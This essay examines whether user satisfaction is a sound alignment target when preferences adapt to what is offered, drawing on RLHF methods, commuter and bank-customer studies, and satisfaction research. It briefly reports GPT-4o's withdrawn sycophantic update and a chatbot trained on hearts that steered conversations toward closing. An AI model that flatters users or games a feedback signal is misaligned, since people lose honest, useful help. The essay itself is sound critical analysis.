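# User satisfaction as an alignment target when preferences adapt to what is offered

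## What does it mean to train an AI system on user satisfaction?

User satisfaction is how well people say a service or system has served them, in ratings, surveys or thumbs up and down. Developers of chatbots, recommender systems and other AI products train their systems on these judgements because they reason that a system its users approve of is probably doing what they want. This is one approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It has a problem when people's approval depends on the options they have been given.

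Suppose a broadband company replaces its telephone help desk with a chatbot. Customers can still reach a person, but only after a forty-minute wait. In the first month, the average rating for support drops from 4.3 out of 5 to 3.1. A year later it has risen to 4.2, and the company uses that year's conversations and ratings to train a new chatbot to give the kind of answer customers rate highly.

The recovery could have several causes. The chatbot may have improved, or customers may have learned how to phrase questions for it. The angriest customers may have moved to another supplier and stopped filling in the survey. Those who stayed may expect less of a help desk than they used to, and so give higher marks to a service that is no better. The average is 4.2 in each case, so the training procedure cannot distinguish between them.

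### From a judgement to a score

Developers use human judgement where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Most people can choose without being able to define a good poem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability.

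The developer first collects comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The next job is to turn a pile of such verdicts into a score for each answer. The usual tool, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model, which bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

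$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An answer of strength 3 therefore beats an answer of strength 1 three times out of four. Developers usually write the strength as an exponential, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, including a negative one. The formula then becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show which of the offered answers people liked better, but not whether any of them was good.

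People cannot compare every answer a chatbot might give, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. Typically this is a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number instead of text. For each pair of answers that a person has compared, training reduces the penalty $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. This penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives" because later training optimises their scores in place of the human judgements themselves.

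The last stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The people who made the comparisons take no part in this stage.

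A thumbs up needs slightly different treatment because it rates one answer rather than comparing several. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used a similar signal in its chatbot. Users can press on a message and leave a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to a tenth, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. They combined it with two reward models trained on paid annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

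Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from live users. The heaviest weighting raised the rate of hearts by 28% and cut the helpfulness score by 16%. Users tend to leave a heart as a conversation closes, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The researchers describe hearts as "practical proxies" and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction.

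### Where users' judgements enter today

Paid raters still supply part of the training signal. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning as one type of training text. Unlike users, raters follow a developer's guidelines, and Han and colleagues turned to hearts because they doubted that annotators share ordinary users' priorities.

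Users contribute more directly through feedback buttons. When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o using thumbs data as a separate reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to opt-outs. Permission to train on these conversations does not establish that OpenAI rewards the model for users' approval.

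Companies also use feedback to decide which finished model to release. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI's tests compare the versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. A company that repeatedly releases the version users like better is selecting for their approval, even if it never uses their ratings to train a reward model.

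Another measure is retention, the share of users who come back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns programmers' reactions to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor's tests measure what users do more than what they say they think. In one test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

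The large laboratories do not train on user satisfaction alone. OpenAI, for example, also rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe. Its account gives no figures for how it weighs these goals, so it is hard to tell from outside how much user satisfaction counts relative to the others.

### Five things that come apart

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, survey answers, side-by-side comparisons and return visits are all often called "user preferences". They measure different things, and none of them measures welfare.

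| | What it is | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How well she says the service served her | She gives her essay a thumbs down, because it is bland |
| Stated preference | What she says she would want | She tells a survey that she would rather have a tutor who made her write |
| Choice | What she takes from the options she has | At eleven at night she asks for a whole essay instead of an outline |
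| Continued use | Whether she comes back | She returns every week, since all her notes are stored there |
| Welfare | How well off she is, whatever she says or does | She goes into the exam a weaker writer than she was in the autumn |

A developer who trained on her choices would build a system that writes essays more readily. One who trained on her survey answer would build a tutor, and one who looked at her weekly visits might see no need to change anything. However, the stored notes can keep her coming back to a service she does not much like, because they create a switching cost, meaning the money, time or learning that a person would lose by moving to another option.

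Some of these measures are correlated. Han and colleagues found that when users' rate of giving hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in their second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. The link is real but modest, and it may not be causal, since users who already meant to stay may give hearts more freely.

Welfare is the furthest from anything a button can record. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, separates a user's immediate desires from the goals behind them and from long-term wellbeing. It accepts reliance on the model that the person "would endorse on reflection". It also distinguishes returning to a friend out of compulsion from returning because the friend adds something to one's life, a difference that a retention figure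 would not show.

### Options, costs and changed preferences

People give each of these signals while facing a particular option set, which is what they could choose from at the time, together with the price, wait and effort attached to each option. Before the change, the broadband customers could reach a person within, say, four minutes. Afterwards, they could use a chatbot at once or wait forty minutes for a person. A chatbot rating of 4.2 from customers who had only the later options is not evidence that they would turn down the earlier one.

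An adaptive preference is a preference that has changed because the options changed, in whatever way and for better or worse. The customer who disliked chatbots and now enjoys not having to phone anyone has one. So does the customer who has given up hoping for a person. (Philosophers, Jon Elster and Amartya Sen among them, use the term more narrowly.)

A cost-driven preference is a preference for an option because of its price, waiting time or effort, and it requires no change of taste. Suppose a customer values help from a person one point above help from the chatbot on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the extra thirty-six minutes of waiting for a person takes away three points. The chatbot is then two points ahead, and the formula predicts that she will pick it 88% of the time. With equal waits, she would pick it 27% of the time. A reward model trained only on these choices, without the waits,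 will score the chatbot as the better service.

A cost-driven preference is one shaped by the customer's costs, which are her wait, her effort and her bill, and not by what the company pays to answer a call. The company changed the options to reduce its own cost, but she may not know about the saving. If the company passes some of it on as a cheaper contract, her bill falls, and she may be glad of the trade. Each cost can also change without the other. For example, a firm can save money in ways that no customer notices, and a queue can lengthen because demand jumped, which saves nobody money. The customer's choice does not reveal whether a supplier set her costs to save money.

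### The assumption at issue

Standard RLHF fits one reward function to people's judgements and then trains a system to score well on it. This is sound if people's preferences are fixed, so that last year's judgements still describe what they want, and if using the system doesn't change the standard they judge it by. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that existing alignment methods depend on these assumptions and that the assumptions are unrealistic. They offer a formal model in which preferences can change.

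Engineers rarely defend the assumption that user feedback shows what users want, because they seldom need to state it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender from the Chinese company Kuaishou, states that user feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences". In its live tests, training on those signals raised watch time by 0.610%, against 0.537% for training on a reward model. People may have watched longer because they got more of what they already wanted, or because they came to want more of what the app was showing them, and watch time cannot distinguish the two. Jackson and colleagues state the assumption as a condition, writing that if the reward "truly captures what users want", then a higher reward means a better model by definition.

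That condition is fairly plausible for a coding tool. Programmers' standard for working code does not come from Cursor, and it is unlikely to shift in the five hours between versions. The condition is less plausible for the broadband company. A year passed between the old help desk and the ratings the company trained on, and throughout that year the company decided how long customers had to wait for a person. Newer ratings would not fix this, because they would come from customers who have been dealing with the chatbot longest.

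## How can a change in what is offered change what people say they want?

The broadband company's rating could have recovered because customers got better at using the chatbot, because they came to expect less, or because the angry ones left. Customers may also have found the chatbot better than they expected, kept using it out of habit, or come to think less of the human help they no longer get. Others may be as unhappy as ever and stay only because leaving would cost too much.

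### Learning that the new option is good

People often don't know how good an option is until they have tried it, and people who are content with what they have may never try anything else. When their usual option disappears, they have to try another. The best evidence on what people choose afterwards comes from a strike.

A strike on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the two days, so many commuters had to find another way to work. Every station was open again by the morning of 7 February. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) examined how many people went back to their old route.

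They used records from Oyster cards, the electronic tickets that passengers touch on a reader as they enter and leave. Their sample was 18,113 people who took the Tube in the morning rush on every normal working day over four weeks, and on at least one strike day. A person's usual journey was the pair of stations she used most before the strike. The economists then compared commuters whom the strike had affected with commuters whom it had not:

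$$m_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta\,\text{post}_t + \gamma\,(\text{post}_t \times \text{affected}_i) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $m_{it}$ is 1 if commuter $i$ makes her usual journey on day $t$ and 0 if she doesn't, $\alpha_i$ is her own tendency to make it, $\beta$ is any change after the strike that everyone shares, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is chance variation. The main quantity is $\gamma$, the extra change among affected commuters. If $\gamma$ is negative, people who had to try another route were less likely to return to their old one.

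The strike made affected commuters less likely to return to their usual journey, but the size of the effect depends on who counts as affected. Among commuters who departed from their usual journey during the strike, the chance of making that journey afterwards fell by 5.7 percentage points more than among the rest. When Larcom and colleagues instead counted people whose usual entry or exit station had closed, the difference was 0.9 points. They prefer the larger estimate because the station-based definition misses passengers who change trains at a closed station, since the records do not show where people change. But commuters partly choose whether to depart from their usual journey, and those who readily do so during a strike may also do so afterwards. The smaller estimate is less exposed to this problem because commuters do not choose which stations close. The effect seems well supported,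 but its size is less certain.

Another estimate uses only the 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey every working day before the strike. A week after it ended, the share taking a different route was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among those affected, again depending on the definition.

The new routes were probably better, since these commuters could have freely gone back to their old ones after the strike. Affected commuters also cut their time on the network by an average of about 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip, relative to the others. That average includes the great majority who went back to their old route, so if the one in twenty who switched account for all of the saving, they saved six or seven minutes each. One commuter from Sydenham to Canary Wharf tried a different starting station during the strike, alternated between the two afterwards, and then settled on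 the new one. This commuter seems to have been comparing them, and Larcom and colleagues doubt that two days is long enough to form a habit.

One reason these people had not found the better route before is the Tube map, which distorts distances so much that the correlation between distance on the map and distance on the ground is only 0.22. Commuters in areas where the map is more distorted were generally less likely to return to their old route. There was weaker evidence that people whose usual line was slow were also less likely to return. Both results suggest that commuters had lacked information.

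It might also have been too much trouble to look. A rational searcher tries a new route if the cost of the trial, $c$, is less than the expected gain:

$$c < \int_z^{\infty} (x - z)\, dF(x)$$

where $z$ is the value of her present route and $x$ is the value of the new one, which she knows only as a range of possibilities $F$. Larcom and colleagues valued a saving of 40 seconds a day over four years and put the right-hand side at about £380. Hardly anyone would need £380 to try another way to work for one day, so they conclude that commuters experiment too little. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) kept the main finding in the published version of the study. Its sample was nearly 100,000 commuters, according to Ormerod, in *Mind the gap*, a newspaper column.

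About 95% of affected commuters got nothing from the strike except delays, which averaged four and a half minutes a trip. Larcom and colleagues estimate that the time saved eventually outweighs the time lost, but they assume the savings last four years, and their data stop a week after the strike. The data also leave out anyone who gave up the Tube, because the sample includes only people who kept travelling every day.

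Two studies from 2025 cover longer periods. Van den Berg (2025), in *Analyzing route choice preferences in response to planned public transport disruptions*, examined several months of travel on the Washington metro before and after a planned disruption. Passengers moved from direct routes towards routes with more changes but less time on the train, and they did not simply return to their old habits. The reasons for the shift are unclear because the statistical models showed some effects in an unexpected direction, probably in part because travel time and the number of changes were closely correlated. Arriagada, Guevara and colleagues (2025), in *An experiential learning-based transit route choice model using large-scale smart-card data*, studied passengers after a new metro line opened. A model in which people learn from their own trips predicted their routes better than a baseline model,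 but only from the fourth week onwards. Until then, passengers seem to have relied on published travel information.

If learning of this kind is common, the preference people had before a change is not necessarily the right one to go back to. A customer who complains about the chatbot in its first month may be as poorly informed as a commuter who has never tried the other line. But the commuters could return to their old route and chose not to, whereas the broadband customers can't return to a four-minute wait. Their continued use of the chatbot is therefore much weaker evidence that they prefer it.

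### Skill and habit

A service can also improve for a customer as she learns to use it, even if the supplier hasn't changed it. In her first month with the chatbot, she types "internet not working" and gets a page of general advice. A year later she types the model of her router and the colour of the warning light, and gets the right fix at once. Her higher rating reflects a real improvement in the help she gets.

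She produced some of the improvement herself, though, so a reward model trained on her ratings would overstate how well the same answers serve somebody new. One way to check is to compare new and experienced customers on the same version of the chatbot. Her skill may also be useless with another supplier, which would give her a reason not to switch.

Habit works differently, because the customer stops comparing. She opens the chatbot because that is what she did last time. Before the strike, some of the London commuters took the same route every morning out of habit, although a better one was open to them. Habit also partly explains why people spend so much time on social media. You can't tell a habit from a preference the person still holds by looking at a log of choices, since both produce the same repeated choice.

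People may also come to like things just because they have encountered them, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, describe the effect as robust across many domains. It can be hard to distinguish from people learning what they already like. Larcom and colleagues mention that British drinkers took to port in the early eighteenth century, when a naval blockade cut off French wine. The drinkers may have discovered a drink that suited them all along, or grown to like what they could get.

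### Lowered expectations

A customer's rating depends on what she expected as well as on what she got. The best-known account of this is the expectation-disconfirmation model, which Oliver (1980) set out in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*. According to *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a university guide to the model, the customer forms an expectation, uses the service, compares the two, and adjusts her view. Disconfirmation is the gap between what she expected and what she got, and it is positive if the service was better than she expected and negative if it was worse. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of people who did and didn't have a flu inoculation, and the results supported it.

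Expectation enters the model twice, as the baseline from which the customer starts and as the standard that the service has to beat. In a simple version, with $E$ for expectation, $Q$ for the quality she experiences, and positive weights $a$ and $b$, satisfaction is

$$S = aE + b(Q - E) = bQ - (b - a)E.$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, satisfaction rises when expectations fall, even though the service is no better. If $a$ is larger, satisfaction falls along with expectations. So whether lowered expectations raise a particular rating is an empirical question.

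Lower expectations can also help only so much. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* (Tse and Wilton, 1988) found in a laboratory experiment that perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, as well as expectation and disconfirmation. Poor service therefore lowers satisfaction even among people who expected it. TheorizeIt's reference page *Expectation confirmation theory* similarly notes that someone who expects bad service and gets it is unlikely to be satisfied. Researchers have therefore proposed other standards that people might use, such as what they want, what they think is fair, or what they have had before. The broadband customer may expect the chatbot to fail and still compare it with the person who used to answer the phone. Her rating recovers only when she stops making that comparison. Oliver's study concerned a single inoculation, so it doesn't show how long that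 would take.

### Thinking less of what is out of reach

People may also come to think less of an option they have given up. The classic experiment is in Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Brehm told 225 students they were helping with consumer research and asked them to rate eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, from 1 to 8. As payment, most of them could choose one of two articles to keep. Brehm had picked each pair using that student's ratings. The students then rated all eight articles again.

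Some students chose between two articles they had rated almost equally, then rated both again without reading anything more about either. Their rating of the rejected article fell by 0.66 points and their rating of the chosen one rose by 0.26, after a correction for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back to the middle. Another thirty students received an article as a gift instead of choosing one. With the same correction, their rating of it did not change.

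Brehm explained this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they have done conflicts with what they think. Someone who has just rejected the radio is uncomfortable thinking about its good points, so she plays them down.

Psychologists repeated the experiment for fifty years with similar results. Then Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that it would give these results even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating, although she does like some of them slightly more than others. She then picks the apple over the banana. Of the six possible orders of preference, three put the apple above the banana:

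- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry is above the banana in two of the three possible rankings. We should therefore expect her to reject the banana again about two times in three, even if her preferences haven't changed. In an earlier experiment of this kind, children picked the previously rejected item 37% of the time. The psychologists compared that figure with 50%, but the right comparison was closer to 33%.

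Brehm's design had a similar weakness. He left out 48 students who chose the article they had first rated lower, and these were the people whose first ratings were most likely to be wrong. (He did check their data, and reported that leaving them out could not account for his main results.)

Chen and Risen then ran their own test. Eighty people ranked fifteen art prints twice, and each person was also asked to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking, and half made it afterward. From the first ranking to the second, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, which had not yet chosen. The difference between the groups was small enough to be chance. In another experiment, 100 people knew that they would get the print they chose, and the figures were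 1.94 and 0.94. Choosing may therefore have a real effect, though this difference was only marginally significant.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof. They built a model that meets all the proof's assumptions but can show no movement, or movement in the opposite direction. They still thought the old design was flawed because it can produce a false effect, though it doesn't always.

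Other researchers corrected the design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies that used a corrected design, with 2,191 participants in total, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021). They found an effect of choice on preferences of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias explained it.

*Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that found no such change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also found none in a large preregistered experiment with real money. They offered people a lottery alongside another that was plainly better or plainly worse, so that chance decided whether a person rejected or chose the first lottery. People later picked that lottery over a third about as often whether they had rejected it or chosen it. But Festinger's theory attributes the discomfort to giving up something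 attractive, and nobody in their experiment had to do that.

People probably value an option slightly less after rejecting it. It is less clear that this applies to the broadband customers, because the company, not the customers, got rid of the quick human line. But each time a customer uses the chatbot to avoid a forty-minute wait, she chooses not to talk to a person, and she may come to think that talking to a person was never much use.

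Chen and Risen's criticism also applies to ordinary customer data. If people who chose the chatbot rate it higher than people who phoned do, the reason may be that they already liked chatbots.

### When nobody changes their mind

Average satisfaction can rise even when no one's rating changes, because the average includes only people who still use the service. *Investigating the Long-Term Impact of Disruptions on Passenger Travel Behavior* raises the possibility that some passengers switch to cars for good after a major disruption. A later survey of passengers would leave them out and might well show higher average satisfaction with the trains.

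Switching costs have the opposite effect on the average. Suppose a customer values a rival's service two points more than her current one, but the time and trouble of switching are equivalent to a loss of three points. She stays, as bank customers often do, and keeps giving low ratings, so the company has high retention and poor ratings. If switching were effortless, she would leave, which would lower the company's retention and improve its ratings. Either figure alone could mislead a developer who treated it as a measure of approval.

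### One set of ratings, three explanations

Suppose 100 customers rate a service at 8 on average when staff provide it. A machine then replaces the staff, and the average falls to 5. Later it rises to 7.

To see what might have happened, suppose each customer's rating is 7 plus the quality she gets minus the quality she expects. This is the simplest form of the expectation-disconfirmation model, in which only the gap between quality and expectation affects the rating. If staff provide a quality of 8 and everyone expects 7, the first rating is 7 + 8 − 7 = 8.

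- **Departure.** The machine works well for 60 customers, who rate it 7, and badly for 40, who rate it 2. The average is (60 × 7 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 5. The 40 leave, and the average of those who remain is 7.
- **Lowered expectations.** The machine provides a quality of 5 to everyone, so the rating falls to 7 + 5 − 7 = 5. Customers then come to expect only 5, and the rating rises to 7 + 5 − 5 = 7.
- **Skill.** The machine again starts at 5 for everyone, but customers learn to use it and the quality they get rises to 7. They still expect 7, so the rating is 7 + 7 − 7 = 7.

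The averages are 8, 5 and 7 in all three cases. Now suppose the company brings the staff back at the same quality of 8.

| | Customers left | Quality from the machine | Expectation | Rating of the machine | Rating when staff return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | 60 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Lowered expectations | 100 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Skill | 100 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

If customers now give a 10 to a service they once rated 8, their expectations have fallen. The service delights them because they had stopped expecting it. If the cause is instead customers leaving or skill improving, the rating is still 8. Counting customers distinguishes these two causes. Tracking individuals does too, because nobody's rating of the machine changes when the cause is customers leaving.

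The company would have to look quickly, because the rating of 10 won't last. As customers get used to the staff again, their expectations will rise. Once they expect 7, as they did at the start, the rating will return to 8.

It would also have to bring back the old waiting time. Suppose the staff return with a queue that lowers the value of their help by two points, to 6. If customers can choose, those who have become skilled with the machine will stay with it because it gives them 7, while those who only lowered their expectations will go back to the staff because the machine gives them 5. With no queue, the staff's help would be worth 8 and both groups would prefer it.

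The London strike came close to this test, because the old routes reopened with normal service after two days. Habit would be a bigger problem for a company that brought its staff back after a year, because some customers would keep using the machine without considering the alternative. The company could ask customers to deal with the staff for a week and then let them choose.

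## What happened to bank customers' preferences when banks moved them to cash machines?

American banks began installing cash machines in 1969, and for at least fifteen years most of their customers kept queuing for tellers. By 2003 more than half of American cardholders used a machine every week. Over those years banks had made the machines better and more common, paid people to try them and, in a few cases, kept customers away from tellers or charged for seeing one. Most customers could still choose a teller throughout, so their growing use of the machines is better evidence of what they wanted than it would be if banks had removed the tellers.

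### The 33% wall

Banks wanted cash machines to give out money after closing time, shorten queues and let them employ fewer tellers. Customers were slow to take to them. *The Money Machines* (Florian, 2004) describes people who were used to watching a teller count out each note and saw the machine as a ploy to keep them away from expensive staff. Luther Simjian, who persuaded a New York bank to try an early machine in the 1960s, recalled that its only users seemed to be a few prostitutes and gamblers who did not want to face a teller.

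Some of the distrust was reasonable. Early machines often broke down or ran out of cash. Carey (1995), in *The Future of Electronic Banking*, reports that at one point in 1971 all forty machines in the United States were out of order. Some banks also charged customers for using the machine but not for using a teller, so customers went back to the counter.

Citibank made the largest investment in cash machines. It announced in 1977 that it would install them throughout New York, and it eventually spent about $160 million on them. Rivals advertised smiling tellers who remembered customers' names. Walter Wriston, then Citibank's chairman, answered that someone who is off to the movies at 7:30 p.m. with no money likes "the soulless machine". In January 1978, seventeen inches of snow fell on New York, and use of the machines rose by 20% during the storm. By 1981, Florian reports, Citibank's share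 of New York deposits had doubled. Depositors could have kept their money at a bank that relied on tellers, so this is fair evidence that many people wanted what the machines offered. But Citibank was also using the storm to advertise heavily, and its share of deposits doesn't measure how many customers it had. In the early 1980s, according to Time's *The Savings Revolution*, the machines handled about 30% of the bank's consumer business, at half the cost of a teller.

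Customers elsewhere were slower to use the machines. By Carey's figures, the number of machines in the country grew from 8,000 in 1978 to 50,000 in 1984. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Banks Renew Effort to Quell Consumers' Aversion to ATMs* reported in April 1985 that only one in three Americans who held a cash card used it. That figure came from Linda Zimmer, an independent researcher, and bankers called it the "33% wall". Spencer Nilson, a rival researcher, put the share at 42%. Among California's five major banks, it ranged from 35% to 60%. Wells Fargo, which had the highest share, credited its practice of putting two machines at every location so that one was always likely to be working. In 2003, American Banker recalled a supposed rule that no more than a third of an institution's customers would ever use the machines.

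Banks used cash incentives to win over customers who still avoided the machines. Independence Bank, in Los Angeles, paid its officers $2 for each customer they persuaded to take a card, and let eight customers pull as many $20 bills as they could from a machine in five minutes. A Bank of America branch manager handed out $5 bills to people in the queue to get them to try the machine. First National Bank of Atlanta had tried demonstrations in 1974, inventing a character called Tillie the Teller and stationing women at the machines to show people how to use them. Zimmer says that monthly transactions per machine soon rose from about 2,000 to 8,000, but eleven years later the bank still could not get more than half of its 200,000 cardholders to use the machines.

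Nato Williams, a 45-year-old secretary in the queue at Independence Bank, had carried a card for two years without using it because she liked to stand in line and talk to everybody. She said that maybe someday she would get curious. Tom Pearce, also in the queue, did not want people looking over his shoulder. Bankers thought that others feared robbery or looking foolish. Trying the machines might settle some of these worries, much as some commuters found a better route because of the Tube strike, but it would not give Williams anyone to talk to.

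Customers' resistance to the machines did eventually weaken. Carey calculates that cash cards took 26 years to reach half of American households, and he wrote in 1995 that many customers preferred machines to tellers. In a Harris poll that American Banker reported in 2003, 78% of cardholders called the machines an important part of their everyday lives, and 54% used one at least once a week.

Cash machines themselves became more reliable and easier to reach. An industry association estimated in 1985 that they worked about 98% of the time, and banks were joining networks that let their customers use other banks' machines. By 2004 the United States had 371,000 machines. A customer who refused to walk half a mile to an unreliable machine in 1975 but used a reliable one on her own street in 2000 may have had the same preferences all along.

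### Banks that restricted tellers

In 1983 Citibank required customers with less than $5,000 in their accounts to use the machines instead of tellers, then withdrew the rule after protests. Sources disagree about the rule's scope. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of two banks*, a short comment from May 1983, describes a rule for Citibank's New York customers and mentions no particular branch. Siegel's *The Computer That Calls Itself A Bank*, a trade article from March 1984, also mentions no branch. Carey, writing more than a decade later, says that Citibank introduced the policy at a single branch. The two earlier sources are closer to the event, but both mention the rule only in passing, so it remains uncertain how widely it applied.

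The rule ended too soon to show whether customers would have come to like the machines. Their reasons for protesting are also unclear. Some presumably wanted a teller, while others may have been content with the machine but objected to the bank reserving its staff for better-off customers.

First Chicago used a price instead, and in 1995 began charging some customers $3 to see a teller, depending on their account's type and activity. American Banker's *Banking's entitlement program* describes the rest of the package: free use of more than 500 cash machines, free telephone banking, and an end to the charge for deposits at a machine. Robin Foote, a senior vice president at the bank, argued that other customers were subsidising people who kept low balances and did all their banking in person. A congresswoman attacked the fee, and the talk show host Jay Leno mocked it. Within a month, Citibank's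 parent, Citicorp, responded by dropping most of its fees for electronic banking, a move that even Foote called "fabulous public relations". Both banks made machines cheaper relative to tellers, but only First Chicago did so by charging for tellers.

First Chicago soon halved the savings balance that entitled a customer to unlimited free teller visits, from $5,000 to $2,500, and raised the monthly allowance of free visits from two to four, according to American Banker's *1st National of Chicago Backs Away From Controversial Teller-Use Fees*. In 1996 it halved the fee on most of the accounts that carried it, as American Banker's *First Chicago NBD to Cut Its Controversial Teller Fee on Most Accounts* reports. By then, more than 80% of bank customers surveyed by the Bank Administration Institute, an industry body, had said they would leave their bank over a teller fee. First Chicago said that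 it had lost very few customers, and that customers now made 80% of their transactions by phone or machine, up from 75% a year earlier.

Fewer customers may have left First Chicago than the survey suggested because it is easy to say you would leave, whereas moving an account takes time. Many customers also never paid the fee, because they kept high balances or stayed within their free visits. The small number who left is therefore poor evidence that customers accepted the charge.

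The rise in machine use from 75% to 80% of transactions means that the tellers' share fell from 25% to 20%. A fee that made the machine $3 cheaper than the teller could have caused this without changing anyone's tastes. Customers leaving the bank could also have caused it. If those who left had used only tellers and had made a quarter of the teller transactions, the machines' share would have risen to 75 / (75 + 18.75), or 80%, without anyone switching. The bank reported minimal losses, so departures are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But both figures come from the bank, and machine use was growing across the country anyway.

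Bank One, First Chicago's successor, dropped the fee in December 2002. ATM Marketplace's *Bank One eliminates teller fee, acknowledges importance of the branch* (2002) reports that more than 400,000 holders of its basic account stopped paying it. Associated Press' *Bank One drops $3 teller fees at its Chicago-area branches* reports that the whole change, which also covered five other cities, affected about 1.2 million customers. It describes the change as part of an effort to win back disgruntled customers. Charlie Scharf, the bank's head of retail, said that banks had done "an awful lot" to get customers out of branches and had since learned that branches matter to them. He planned thirty more branches in the Chicago area.

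This seems to conflict with the minimal losses reported in 1996. The executives who reported those losses were defending their own policy, while Scharf, who arrived later, was announcing a new one. Both accounts could be right if unhappy customers stayed at first and left over the following years, as competitors built branches nearby.

Lloyds ran into similar trouble in Britain. ATM Marketplace's *Lloyds scraps tellers for ATMs, angers customers* (2002) reports that the bank replaced staff with machines at branches in Reading, and that customers threatened to bank elsewhere until it brought the tellers back. Cash machines had been in Britain since 1967, so customers had had decades to get used to them. They could be happy to have cash machines and still object to having no tellers.

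### Satisfied or stuck?

Buell, Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?*, used the records of a large American bank to try to separate two reasons customers stay, satisfaction and switching costs. For each of 26,924 customers, they had the number of transactions made through each channel in 2003, a rating of overall satisfaction with the bank from 1 to 5, and whether the customer still had an account at the end of 2004. The average rating was 4.15, and about 6% of customers had closed all their accounts.

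The researchers counted four channels as self-service. They expected two of them, online banking and online bill payment, to make it hard to switch banks, because a customer who moves has to learn a new website and re-enter the details of everyone she pays. The other two, cash machines and automated phone menus, work in much the same way at every bank.

They then estimated two equations, along with a simpler one that left satisfaction out:

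$$S_i = a_0 + a\,x_i + \text{controls}, \qquad R_i = c_0 + c\,x_i + d\,S_i + \text{controls}$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of customer $i$'s transactions that she makes through self-service, $S_i$ is her satisfaction, and $R_i$ is 1 if she stays with the bank and 0 if she leaves. The controls include her age, her balances and how long she has been a customer. The part of the link between self-service and staying that is explained by satisfaction equals $a \times d$. The researchers treat the rest, $c$, as the effect of switching costs.

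| Share of transactions through | Satisfaction | Staying | Staying, at equal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-service | −0.028 (p = 0.196) | 0.0087 (p = 0.104) | 0.0092 (p = 0.086) |
| High-switching-cost channels | −0.012 (p = 0.666) | 0.0327 (p < 0.01) | 0.0329 (p < 0.01) |
| Low-switching-cost channels | −0.035 (p = 0.135) | −0.0015 (p = 0.798) | −0.0009 (p = 0.875) |
| Cash machines | −0.044 (p = 0.083) | −0.0054 (p = 0.383) | −0.0048 (p = 0.444) |
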